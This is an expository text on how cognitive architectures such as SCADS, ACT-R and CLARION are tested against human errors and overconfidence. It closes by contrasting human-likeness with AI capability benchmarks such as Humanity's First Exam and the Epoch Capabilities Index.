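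Siegler and Jeff Shrager built a program called SCADS, for Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation, to explain how children choose between strategies and invent new ones. For each problem, it stores the strength of the link to every answer it has given, including wrong ones. If it miscounts 4 + 3 and gets 6, the link from 4 + 3 to 6 becomes a little stronger. It can recall an answer directly only if the link is strong enough to pass a confidence threshold, and otherwise it counts.

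Suppose the link from 2 + 2 to 4 has a strength of 0.8, while 4 + 3 is linked to 7 at 0.4 and to 5, 6 and 8 at 0.2 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the program recalls the answer to 2 + 2 but counts to solve 4 + 3. With a threshold of 0.1, it would sometimes recall a wrong answer to 4 + 3. Children should therefore count on their fingers for the same problems that cause the most errors. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook summary of Siegler's data, reports this pattern in four- and five-year-olds, who usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 but counted for 4 + 3.

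SCADS discovers new strategies by editing the ones it has. As a strategy becomes familiar, it needs less attention, and the program uses the freed attention to examine the strategy's steps. It removes steps that repeat earlier work, such as counting the same three fingers twice. If starting from the larger number has proved faster or more accurate, it makes that a rule. Before it tries a new strategy, it checks that both numbers would still contribute to the total.

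*SCADS* (1998) lists eight similarities between the program and children. Both keep using a variety of strategies for a long time and choose sensibly among them. They discover the same strategies in the same order, without trial and error or having to fail first. They apply a new strategy narrowly at first, and more widely after meeting hard problems. Some of these similarities pass the second half of repair theory's test, because a program that found the min strategy by trying nonsensical methods would not have behaved like a child.

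However, the eight similarities are qualitative, so they don't measure how closely the model fits, and another mechanism may produce many of them. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* accounts for children's discoveries without assuming that they monitor and rewrite their own strategies. In its model, children reconstruct what a teacher showed them and then infer better procedures under pressure to be quick and accurate. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, recast the theory behind SCADS in an architecture inspired by language models. They keep principles such as recalling an answer only when confident, so the evidence may support those principles more than the details of the original program.

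SCADS also covers only addition with small whole numbers. *A Unified Model of Arithmetic* points out that earlier models of arithmetic typically deal with a single type of number, although children have to learn several. A researcher who builds a new program for each task can choose mechanisms to suit the errors in that task, but has less freedom to do so when working within a cognitive architecture.

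### How ACT-R makes memory errors

ACT-R has no list of bugs. Its memory errors happen when the program looks for one fact and retrieves another. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013), in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, give the activation of a stored fact as a sum of four terms:

activation = base level + spreading activation + partial matching + noise

The base level is higher for facts that the program has used often or recently. Spreading activation favours facts related to what the program is currently processing. Partial matching subtracts a penalty for any difference between the fact and the request. When the program looks up 3 + 4, the stored fact 3 + 5 = 8 gets a small penalty, and 3 + 9 = 12 a larger one. Noise is a random amount that changes with each attempt, so the program doesn't always retrieve the best match.

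The usual choice rule in ACT-R gives the probability of retrieving fact i as

P(i) = exp(Aᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ / t), where t = √2 × s

Here A is activation before noise, s is the noise setting, and the sum covers all competing facts. The √2 accounts for noise in both competitors. With s = 0.25, t is about 0.354. If the right fact has one competitor whose activation is 1.5 units lower, the program retrieves the competitor about 1.4% of the time, rising to about 20% if the gap is only 0.5. Lebiere and colleagues print the rule without the √2, which would make these figures 0.25% and 12%.

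In the model, differences between numbers run from 0 to 1, and the penalty is twice the difference. A fact that differs from the request by 0.25 is therefore penalized 0.5 units, and one that differs by 0.75 is penalized 1.5 units. As a result, near misses are common and wild answers are rare, although nobody programmed the model to make particular mistakes.

The noise setting controls both the number and the kind of errors. Doubling it to 0.5 raises the rate of the near miss to about 33% and that of the wild answer to about 11%, so the near miss is only 3 times as likely as the wild answer, down from 14 times. A modeller who increases the noise to match a child's error rate therefore also changes the predicted mix of wrong answers, and comparing that mix with the child's actual answers can show that the model is wrong.

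Lebiere had earlier used these mechanisms to model children's arithmetic. According to the 2013 paper, the model reproduced several features of primary-school children's mistakes. Wrong answers clustered around the right one and tended to be too low. Some were answers to other problems in the table, while others were not in the table. Like children, the model also did better on problems with two equal numbers, such as 4 + 4.

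### One model, four biases

The 2013 model is a test of whether the same memory mechanisms can explain errors of judgement. Volunteers acted as intelligence analysts in six tasks. In the first three, they watched events by different groups appear on a map and estimated the probability that each group was responsible for a new event. In the other three, they used rules to revise their estimates as evidence arrived. One rule was that an event inside a group's region is twice as likely to be that group's work. Volunteers also divided resources among the groups, and their score was the amount they had given to the group that turned out to be responsible.

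Lebiere and colleagues looked for four biases:

- **Anchoring** is revising an estimate too little when new evidence arrives. They counted people as anchored when their estimates were less certain than the evidence justified.
- **Confirmation bias** is favouring evidence for what one already believes. Here it appeared as too much certainty, or as a preference for evidence about the leading suspect.
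- **Representativeness** meant judging by how typical an event was of a group while ignoring how active the group was.
- **Probability matching** is dividing resources in proportion to the probabilities. If these are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, matching earns 30 points on average, while putting everything on the likeliest group earns 40.

The model rarely calculates. When it has to double a probability, it retrieves similar cases and averages their answers, giving more weight to those with higher activation. Averaging lowers high estimates, which looks like anchoring, and can raise low ones too much, which looks like confirmation bias. Probability matching comes from the model's experience in the early tasks, where it must put all its resources on one group and sometimes scores nothing. When it later retrieves those cases, it spreads its resources.

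The researchers first compared the model with 45 employees of MITRE, an American research organisation. The model did all six tasks with the same settings and kept its memories from one task to the next. In the first task, certainty was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible estimates averaged 0.51, people's estimates 0.11 and the model's 0.08. Across the tasks, the model accounted for about 65% of the variation in people's bias scores (R² = 0.645).

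In the fifth task, the model correctly predicted whether people as a group would be too certain or not certain enough in 39 of 40 cases, but always predicting too little certainty would have been right in 30 or 31. In the fourth task, people tended to give one kind of evidence, the coloured regions on the map, too much weight, while the model tended to give it too little.

The more demanding test used 103 students at Penn State University, whose data were not available when the researchers built the model. The researchers changed no settings and added no new knowledge, yet the model still accounted for about 59% of the variation in bias. This suggests that the first result was not just a product of fitting.

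Other results held up less well. In the first task, the model had closely matched changes in how near the MITRE employees' estimates came to the best possible ones, with an R² of 0.93, but for the students the R² was 0.01. The students reasoned better than the employees, and the paper suggests that they used strategies the model lacked. The model predicted the students' scores for dividing resources much better, with an R² of at least 0.94 in the last three tasks. But part of that agreement would be expected anyway, because both the model and the students score badly whenever an unlikely group turns out to be responsible.

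According to the paper, nobody engineered the biases into the model. That is fair for anchoring, which follows from averaging memories, but less fair for representativeness. The modellers chose to have the program judge each group by the centre of its activity, which leaves out how many events the group was responsible for, so that number could not affect the model's judgements.

In *A Computational Perspective on Some Cognitive Illusions*, Forbus (2021) compares biases to optical illusions, which have taught psychologists a lot about vision. He calls the ACT-R model interesting but doubts that it can be extended to most reasoning. The model stores each case as a list of features, while explanations and causal models depend on how things are related.

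Human errors can also force changes to an architecture. The PSI architecture is based on the assumption that biases evolved to help people satisfy their needs, and that greater skill reduces them. But researchers had found that people who are good with numbers can show more political bias. In *The Logic of Bias*, Lutsevich, Dunn and Hendler (2025) ran two studies that gave evidence against general effects of attention or habit as the explanation. They think the effect is specific to groups with strong loyalties, and propose revising PSI so that it can make the same mistake.

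### Why the inference is not a proof

All these arguments go from similar errors to a similar mechanism, although, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out, shared errors do not prove a shared strategy. The reply is that the argument was always about probability. A match is good evidence when it would be unlikely without a shared mechanism. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the match = odds before × (probability of the match if the mechanism is shared / probability if it is not)

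Suppose a teacher thinks the odds are 1 to 9 that a child is taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The child then writes 25, 57 and 242 for the three problems at the start. The probability of exactly those answers might be 0.9 if the child is making this error, allowing for slips, and 0.001 if not. The odds then become 100 to 1 in favour. If the child had written 35 for 58 − 23, the odds would hardly have changed, because correct subtraction also gives 35.

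The 1 in 1,000 is the difficult number to estimate. It has to come from serious alternative explanations, which don't include writing digits at random, a method that would produce those seven digits about once in ten million attempts. The number of serious alternatives depends on what the match is supposed to show. Few other procedures would give 25, 57 and 242, so the answers are strong evidence that the child swaps the digits. They are weaker evidence that the child reached an impasse and repaired it, because, as Brown and VanLehn acknowledge, Richard Young and Tim O'Shea had modelled many of the same bugs without any impasses, by editing the rules of correct subtraction.

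A match is also less surprising when few errors were possible, as with a bias that can go in only two directions, or when the modeller adjusted the program until it matched. Because such adjustment weakens the evidence, the bugs found after repair theory predicted them deserve extra weight, as do the students whose biases the ACT-R model predicted without adjustment. Formal critics of model fitting take the objection to adjustment much further.

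## Overconfidence on wrong answers as a test of an architecture

CLARION, an architecture that combines explicit rules with practised tendencies, is the usual example of a model tested on its confidence as well as its answers. Students who were about to get a puzzle wrong felt closer to the solution than students who were about to get it right, and a CLARION simulation produced the same pattern. How much we can learn about CLARION from this match depends on what determines people's confidence, which psychologists have disagreed about for decades.

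### How sure people are when they are wrong

In a typical calibration study, volunteers answer two-choice questions and say how likely each answer is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked volunteers whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The volunteers were right about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was about 68%.

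Overconfidence usually shrinks as questions get easier, and people tend to be underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *The trouble with overconfidence* reports that people similarly overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. But they think they are worse than others at difficult tasks and better than others at easy ones. The paper distinguishes both errors from overprecision, which is being too certain that a belief is accurate, and finds that overprecision is more persistent. So a modeller who reports that a program is overconfident "like people" has to specify the kind of overconfidence and the difficulty of the task.

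Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, came to the subject through a 1975 experiment in which he asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with their English equivalents, in this case "deep" and "shallow". They did a little better than chance, and they seemed to know when they were right. They were correct on 54% of the matches they called wild guesses and on 66% of those they thought reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to see how they could tell good guesses from bad ones in an unfamiliar language.

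In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat explains that people were more confident when they chose the popular answer, and that their confidence had seemed to track the truth only because the popular answer is usually right. In a second experiment, he deliberately included many pairs that most people would match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong matches than in their right ones.

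The same thing happened with general knowledge, when 41 people answered 105 questions, many of them chosen to be deceptive. Average confidence was 70.9% in popular answers and 64.6% in unpopular ones, and the gap widened to about 20 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Koriat measured how closely each person's confidence matched their accuracy, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most got wrong, so on theDECEPTIVE questions people tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If no two confidence ratings were tied, these correlations would equal type-2 AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.38.

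Koriat found this reversal again when people judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. But in all these experiments he had picked items that would mislead people. The results show what happens to confidence when most people are wrong, but give little evidence of how often most people are wrong in everyday life.

### How CLARION monitors its own reasoning

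Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005), in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture*, argue that monitoring should be built into any architecture. Their architecture, CLARION, has separate subsystems for action, general knowledge, motivation and metacognition. The metacognitive subsystem can set goals, select which information the other subsystems use, select a method of reasoning, change the other subsystems' settings, or interrupt them. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) cite CLARION as an example of a hierarchical design, in which special modules monitor and modify ordinary cognition.

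Confidence comes from a part of this subsystem called the monitoring buffer, which keeps track of how strongly the program's reasoning supports each possible conclusion. It divides the strength S of a conclusion by the total for all the conclusions:

relative strength of i = Sᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼ

A conclusion with a strength of 0.6 and no rivals has a relative strength of 1. If it has two rivals that are just as strong, its relative strength falls to 0.33, although the support for it hasn't changed.

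Sun and colleagues used this measure to simulate a 1986 experiment by Janet Metcalfe. She gave 134 psychology students a puzzle in the form of a story. Every ten seconds, they wrote down a "warmth rating" of how close they felt to the solution, from 0 for "cold" to 10 for certainty. Of these students, 43 gave the right solution and 44 gave a wrong one. The last rating before answering was higher on average among the students who were wrong than among those who were right.

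Sun and colleagues adopt Metcalfe's explanation that the story was ambiguous. Students who thought of only one explanation had nothing to weigh it against, so they felt close to the solution, but their first idea was often wrong. Those who thought of several felt less certain, but had to compare them and were more likely to end up with the best one.

In CLARION, the metacognitive subsystem first filters out irrelevant information, such as the time and place of the experiment, and selects a method of reasoning. The program then applies its rules one step at a time. Each rule has the form "if this event happens, then that might be the answer", and different rules can suggest different answers to the same event. When asked for a rating, the program reports the relative strength of the conclusion it has chosen. It gives a conclusion as its answer when that conclusion has more than half of the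 total strength.

Some of the simulated students had only a few of these rules, and others had more. The results were as follows:

| Simulated students | Second-to-last rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| Wrong solution | 5.09 | 5.24 |

### How close the match was

Sun and colleagues write that the simulation captured the human data "rather accurately", but they don't print the students' average ratings, so readers can only make a rough comparison with the program from the paper's significance tests. For the last rating, the test statistic F was 15.0 for 70 students and 92.8 for 300 simulated ones. If the right and wrong groups were about equal in size, the gap between their average ratings is 2√(F/N) standard deviations, where N is the number of real or simulated students. That gap is 0.93 for the students and 1.11 for the program.

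The program therefore got the direction of the effect right and its size about right. However, with only 70 students, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, and a wide range of models would produce a figure inside it. The program's F is much larger mostly because the simulation included more students, so it isn't a sign of success.

The paper doesn't report any search for settings that would bring the program's ratings closer to the students'. But its authors chose which simulated students had many rules and which had few, and that choice accounts for most of the result. Relative strength is a share of a total, so a simulated student with more competing answers will nearly always have a lower rating. The other half of the result, that students with more ideas are more often right, depends on how the program compares the ideas, which the paper describes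 only in general terms. A more demanding test would be to count the explanations each real student considered, give the program the same number, and see whether it predicted that student's warmth.

Metcalfe's experiment is best known for the finding that warmth tends to climb before a wrong solution. The simulation provides much less evidence on this. Before wrong solutions, the program's average rating rose by only 0.16 between the last two ratings, and the paper gives no earlier ones. If warmth is ten times relative strength, the simulated students who reached the right solution had an average relative strength of 0.33 at their last rating. That is well below the 0.5 they needed to answer, so their leading conclusion must have gained a lot of strength in the final seconds. This would look like a sudden insight, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

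Later work casts doubt on whether warmth ratings detect insight. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, gave 80 students 20 verbal puzzles and compared their warmth ratings with their reports of an "Aha!" moment. Across individual puzzles, the correlation between a sudden rise in warmth and a reported insight was only 0.08. Even when warmth had risen gradually, students reported an insight about half the time. Laukkonen and Tangen suggest that people can feel they are making progress on one idea and then suddenly drop it for another.

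Because they analysed only correct solutions, their results don't contradict Metcalfe's comparison, but they do suggest another explanation for it. Students who were about to be right may have given low warmth ratings because they had no idea until the answer came to them, whereas CLARION's explanation requires that they were weighing several ideas. Asking students to think aloud could help decide between the two explanations.

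Calling the result overconfidence is also a stretch. A warmth of 5.2 out of 10 is not a claim to have a 52% chance of being right, so accuracy can't be subtracted from it. The program reproduced a failure of confidence discrimination. If the ratings were normally distributed, their type-2 AUROC would be about 0.26 for the students and 0.22 for the program, both far below chance.

The CLARION group has also simulated how people draw conclusions from their own ignorance. In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun quote someone who was asked whether Henry Kissinger was six foot six. The person reasoned that if he were, they would know he was very tall, and since they didn't, he probably wasn't. In the simulation, the metacognitive subsystem changes the goal when no conclusion has much support. The program then answers no if it has many rules about the subject,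 and gives no verdict if it has none.

The human evidence here is a few quoted conversations, so the match is only qualitative. But the mechanism implies a mistake that researchers could look for in people who know a lot about rivers. They should be more likely to wrongly deny that an unfamiliar river is long than novices, who should say "I don't know".

### Judging a monitor by its mistakes or by its usefulness

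Few architectures with metacognition have been tested this way. Nolte and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep a record of their own reasoning. They report that CLARION was evaluated by comparing it with people, with particular attention to whether it makes the same kinds of error, such as overconfidence in wrong answers. They group it with SCADS, a model of children's addition that was also checked against human behaviour.

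A more familiar way to evaluate a component is to switch it off and see whether performance gets worse. Nolte and colleagues found quantitative tests of this kind for only about 17% of the architectures. In one test, a tutoring system built on the architecture CARINA recommended a usable resource 98% of the time with its memory of past events and 71% without it. With ACT-R, using records of past attempts generally made performance on a problem-solving task worse, except when the researchers randomised the problems or made them smaller. This comparison isn't useful for some programs. SCADS, for example, would probably be unable to learn without its record of past attempts.

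CLARION is most confident in its wrong answers. This would be a flaw in a tutoring system, but it supports CLARION as a model of people, because people show the same overconfidence. Switching off CLARION's monitoring could show whether the monitoring helps the program solve puzzles, but not whether people monitor themselves in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also argue that their result would be hard to reproduce in other architectures. ACT-R would calculate something like relative strength when choosing what to retrieve, but by design the model would have no access to the result, so it could not report it as warmth. They anticipate the objection that an architecture explains more if metacognition comes out of its ordinary mechanisms than if its designers add a part for it. They answer that this constraint is of little benefit if the architecture can't account for most of what people do.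 That is fair if CLARION's extra part explains many findings. But one reversed difference between two groups doesn't do much to justify a whole subsystem, especially when simpler models of memory and choice also produce confident mistakes.

### Does the experiment create the bias?

This test assumes that a model of the mind should reproduce overconfidence. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that much of it came from how the questions were chosen. They proposed that people answer from cues. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone might choose the one with a team in the top football league. If that cue picks the larger city 80% of the time, 80% confidence is justified. But people who write quizzes like surprising answers, so they tend to choose pairs for which the cue fails. Volunteers then look overconfident even though they have judged the cue's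 reliability correctly.

They tested this with pairs of cities drawn at random from a list of large West German cities, and overconfidence disappeared. The same volunteers were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions.

In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed to a different cause, random error in people's judgements. They showed that it could make people look both overconfident and underconfident in the same data, depending on the analysis. Answers given with 95% confidence will include some whose confidence was too high by accident, so on average fewer than 95% of them will be right. If the researcher instead starts with the questions that people nearly always get right, random error will mostly have pushed confidence down, and people will seem underconfident.

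On two-choice questions, noise can also raise average confidence. Suppose someone has no idea which answer is right, but passing impressions lead them to give the first answer sometimes a 40% chance of being right and sometimes 60%. When they give it 40%, they choose the second answer and report 60% confidence, so they are always 60% confident but right half the time. If the same noise moves a justified judgement of 80% to 70% or 90%, their average confidence is still 80%. So noise alone can make people more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

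If these explanations are right, a model that is overconfident on every set of questions, with or without noise, has the wrong mechanism, even if its average overconfidence in one experiment exactly matches the human figure.

### Koriat's sampling model

Koriat's own model is simple enough to work out by hand. Each question can bring to mind a large pool of clues, such as facts, associations and hunches, and people with similar experience share much the same pool. A person draws a few clues, each supporting one of the two answers, and picks the answer with more support. Confidence depends on how much those clues agree.

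Koriat assumes that people draw about seven clues from a pool before answering. When people had to list their reasons first, they gave only 3.17 on average, but he thinks many clues are hard to put into words. If 70% of the pool favours one answer, seven draws will lead to that answer 87% of the time. On average, about 74% of the clues drawn will support the chosen answer when it is the popular one, compared with 61% when it is the unpopular one. People who give the popular answer should therefore be surer of it than people who give the unpopular one, whether or not it is true.

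The model also shows how much the choice of questions matters. Call a question fair if 70% of the clues favour the right answer, and misleading if 70% favour the wrong one. For simplicity, let confidence be the share of the seven clues that support the chosen answer. (Koriat's own formula, 1 − √(pq), where p and q are the shares of clues for and against, puts the answers in the same order.) The same simulated person would then score as follows on three tests:

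| Misleading questions | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 73% | −15 points | 0.79 |
| One in five | 72% | 73% | 0 points | 0.60 |
| Half | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 0.50 |

The person does not change from row to row, but an observer would report underconfidence from the first test alone and severe overconfidence from the last alone.

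According to Koriat, people monitor how reliably they would give the same answer, while researchers mark them on whether it is true. This leads to predictions that the other models don't make directly. Confidence should predict whether a person will repeat an answer. It did in the general-knowledge study, where people repeated 95% of the answers they gave with above-median confidence and 74% of the rest. The pattern should also hold for questions without a right answer. When people judged statements such as "every problem has a solution" several times, they were more confident when they gave their usual response.

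Koriat reports that people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one. This is hard to reconcile with any model that simply counts support. Presumably a fourth reason is hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the answer is weak. Neither a vote among clues nor CLARION's relative strength includes the effect of this difficulty.

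### Dougherty's memory model

Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden (1999) adapted MINERVA-DM from an earlier memory model by Douglas Hintzman to explain many different findings about how people judge likelihood. The model stores each experience as its own trace, a list of features, some of which are never recorded. A question activates all the traces at once. Each trace's activation is its similarity to the question, cubed, so a perfect match counts as 1 and a half match as only 0.125. Judged likelihood depends on the activation of the relevant traces.

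In *Integration of the Ecological and Error Models of Overconfidence*, Dougherty (2001) used this model to combine the two explanations that attribute overconfidence to the experiment. The traces come from the person's surroundings, so they contain the cues Gigerenzer and his colleagues described. Because the traces are incomplete, the judgements also contain the random error Erev and his colleagues described.

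The model predicts that more experience and better recording of each experience should each reduce random error, and therefore overconfidence, even if the questions stay the same. Neither CLARION's warmth simulation nor the basic version of Koriat's model predicts this. Judgements are more stable when they average more independent traces, and four times as many traces would halve the random error. Dougherty's earlier dissertation, *Integration of the ecological and error models of overconfidence*, reports three experiments that confirmed both predictions.

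However, more experience should not correct every error. If a cue points to the wrong answer, the model predicts that a person with a thousand accurate memories of that cue will be misled more reliably than a person with ten. Experts should therefore make the same confident mistake repeatedly on misleading questions.

### RTNet and the rules for confidence

RTNet, a neural network described by Farshad Rafiei, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev in 2024, takes pictures as input. Ordinary image-recognition networks give the same answer to the same picture every time, after the same amount of computation. RTNet varies its internal connections at random from moment to moment, adds up the resulting evidence for each answer, and responds when one total reaches a threshold. It therefore makes different mistakes on different occasions and takes longer on difficult pictures.

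The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people identifying images of digits. RTNet's accuracy, response times and confidence for individual pictures correlated with people's, including on pictures not used in its training. Koriat's model needs data on which answers people chose for an item before it can predict their confidence. A network that works from the picture itself can in principle pick out a badly written 5 that people will confidently call a 3, and predict how quickly they will answer.

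To produce a confidence rating, a model like this needs a rule for turning the evidence into a number, and researchers have proposed several. The obvious one uses the chosen answer's share of the evidence, as CLARION does. Another uses the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. These two rules can rank the same pictures differently. Suppose in one picture the digit 3 gets 50% of the evidence and 5 gets 40%, while in another 3 gets 45% and no other digit gets more than 10%. The share rule gives higher confidence for the first picture, but the gap rule gives higher confidence for the second, where 3 leads by at least 35 points instead of 10.

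With only two possible answers, both rules always rank confidence in the same order, because the gap is twice the share minus one. Most classic studies of overconfidence used two-choice questions, so they can't show which rule is right. In 2020 Hsin-Hung Li and Wei Ji Ma gave people a visual task with three choices and found that the gap explained their confidence better than the probability of the chosen answer did. If that holds for puzzles too, CLARION has the wrong formula, even though it correctly predicts the direction of Metcalfe's result.

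Under a third rule, confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer. Strengthening the evidence for every answer at once would then make people more confident without making them more accurate. Neither relative strength nor a vote among a fixed number of clues predicts this, so an experiment that varied the total evidence but not the balance between answers could distinguish this rule from the other two.

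### Turning the objection into a test

Given the arguments about question sampling and noise, the most useful experiment would test people and the program on two sets of questions from the same subject, one drawn at random and the other chosen to be misleading. A program with 10 points of overconfidence built in would be overconfident on both. A program that uses cues as people do should, with the same settings, be close to calibrated on the random set and overconfident on the misleading one.

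To check separately for overconfidence caused by noise, a researcher can have each person answer every question several times, then average the probabilities they gave to one particular answer before working out which answer they favoured overall. For the person with no knowledge whose judgement wavered between 40% and 60%, the average is 50%, and the 10 points of overconfidence disappear. For Koriat's simulated person on the test where half the questions are misleading, averaging over many repetitions gives 70% confidence and 50% accuracy. Overconfidence falls only from 23 points to 20, because nearly all of it came from the questions. A model should match both people's overconfidence before averaging and the amount by which averaging reduces it.

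Metcalfe's experiment can't provide either check, since it used one puzzle and each student solved it once. Koriat's results suggest that the direction of the warmth effect depends on the puzzle. On a puzzle where the first idea that comes to mind is usually right, students with only one idea should give high warmth ratings and be correct. CLARION ought to predict this reversal, because a simulated student whose only rule leads to the right answer would have a high relative strength. Running CLARION on randomly selected puzzles, without changing its settings, would be a much better test than the original simulation.

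Random sampling doesn't always make people well calibrated, so a model that was well calibrated on every random sample would also be wrong. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states. People were clearly overconfident about which state had the higher rate of high-school graduation, because they had strong impressions about this but little knowledge. A model of confidence has to reproduce the overconfidence these impressions cause, so its builders must find out what people believe about the states before they test the model's confidence.

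## The case for measuring what a system can do

Many people who build AI systems judge them only by how well they do the job. They see human errors as defects, caused by things like fatigue and a small short-term memory, and see no reason to build them into a machine. A program that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones may be a good model of students solving puzzles, but it would be a poor choice for diagnosing patients. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their standard AI textbook that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that real pigeons would mistake for pigeons.

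Imitating people also limits how good a system can get. If a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, a program that copies the doctor perfectly will be right on 80% too, and any improvement will make it a worse copy.

### Theories that have to work

Some builders of cognitive architectures also prioritize what their systems can do. Soar's developers, for example, have increasingly focused on making capable agents. Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise in 1997, where completing the mission mattered more than matching human reaction times from a laboratory.

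Allen Newell, who helped create Soar, thought psychologists should care about what a system can do too. He complained that theories of short-term memory proposed limits on what people can hold in mind without showing that anyone with those limits could act intelligently. People can follow the plots of novels, so a theory that reproduces every slip in a memory experiment but implies that nobody could read a novel must be wrong.

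In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, two of ACT-R's main developers, turned Newell's requirements into the Newell Test, which has twelve criteria. Nine are things minds do, such as using language, drawing on vast knowledge and coping with the unexpected. The other three are about whether such a mind could develop in a child, evolve, and run on a brain. Anderson and Lebiere added that a theory must fit the details of human behaviour. They wanted a theory of human chess to be able to play chess, but they didn't regard Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as a theory of how people play.

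Some of the criteria already cover both what a system can do and how closely it matches people. The first is that a theory be "computationally universal with failure", meaning that it could in principle carry out any procedure but would make mistakes as people do. Another is that the program could respond as fast as a person, given the time assigned to each mental step.

Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, an older family of neural-network models, from "worst" to "best" on twelve criteria. Both theories got one of the top two grades on five of them. ACT-R did best on timing and connectionism on its fit with the brain, and both got the bottom grade on evolution. Since Anderson and Lebiere had built ACT-R, the grades are more useful as a list of gaps in the theories than as a ranking.

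*Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) objects that the test rewards a theory for covering many areas when it should try to exclude false predictions. Language models have strengthened this objection. A current model would get high marks for knowledge and language, but those marks would be little evidence that it remembers or forgets as people do.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark measures whether a system can do a task, without requiring its behavior to match people's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for simple questions that leading models still get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel failed it at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried each of 315 questions without calculators or other tools, and the researchers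 kept only the questions that at least three of the four got right. Further checks left 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants.

Each model answered every question six times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each final answer yes or no against a reference answer or marking guide. The usual headline score is the share of answers marked yes, which was 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

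Almost every step of this process discards information that a cognitive modeller would want. The researchers removed the model's reasoning before grading. A grade of "no" doesn't record which wrong answer the model gave, and an average doesn't record which questions it missed. People gave 50 wrong answers to the 136 original questions, and the researchers attributed all 50 to human error. A psychologist might have started with those answers, but they don't affect any model's score.

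Some evaluators compress the results further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, so that

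expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

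The index lets researchers follow progress after individual benchmarks have become too easy. But its slopes are always positive, so the formula implies that the more capable of two solvers should do better on every benchmark. People and models are hard to place on a single scale of this kind because they are good at different things. On the 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%) and best on vision (84%). The 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested on the final benchmark did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%).

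The two sets of questions differ, so only the order can be compared, and even that may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. To find mathematical questions that models fail, the writers may have had to make them more awkward for people too.

### The same answers marked twice

Suppose a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and two systems attempt the same six subtractions:

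| Problem | Right answer | Pupil | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 79 − 46 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| 64 − 12 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 43 | 57 |
| 70 − 26 | 44 | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| **Correct** | | 3 of 6 | **5 of 6** | 3 of 6 |
| **Same as pupil** | | | 2 of 6 | **5 of 6** |

System A is better at calculating, but System B is a better model of the pupil. Kappa is −0.33 between A and the pupil and 1 between B and the pupil. B and the pupil gave different wrong answers to the last problem, but this doesn't lower their kappa because it only compares whether answers are right or wrong.

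The systems' answers are marked twice in the same way, first against the correct answers and then against the pupil's. If the pupil had made no mistakes, the two answer keys would be identical and so would the scores. The ranking can reverse only because the pupil gets some problems wrong, so a test that people find very easy can hardly distinguish a humanlike system from an accurate one.

### A bar to pass or a target to hit

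Capability evaluators usually treat the human score as a minimum to reach. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the full set, so it has roughly met that standard. A cognitive modeller would treat 90.8% as a score to match, and would say the model scored 7 points too high.

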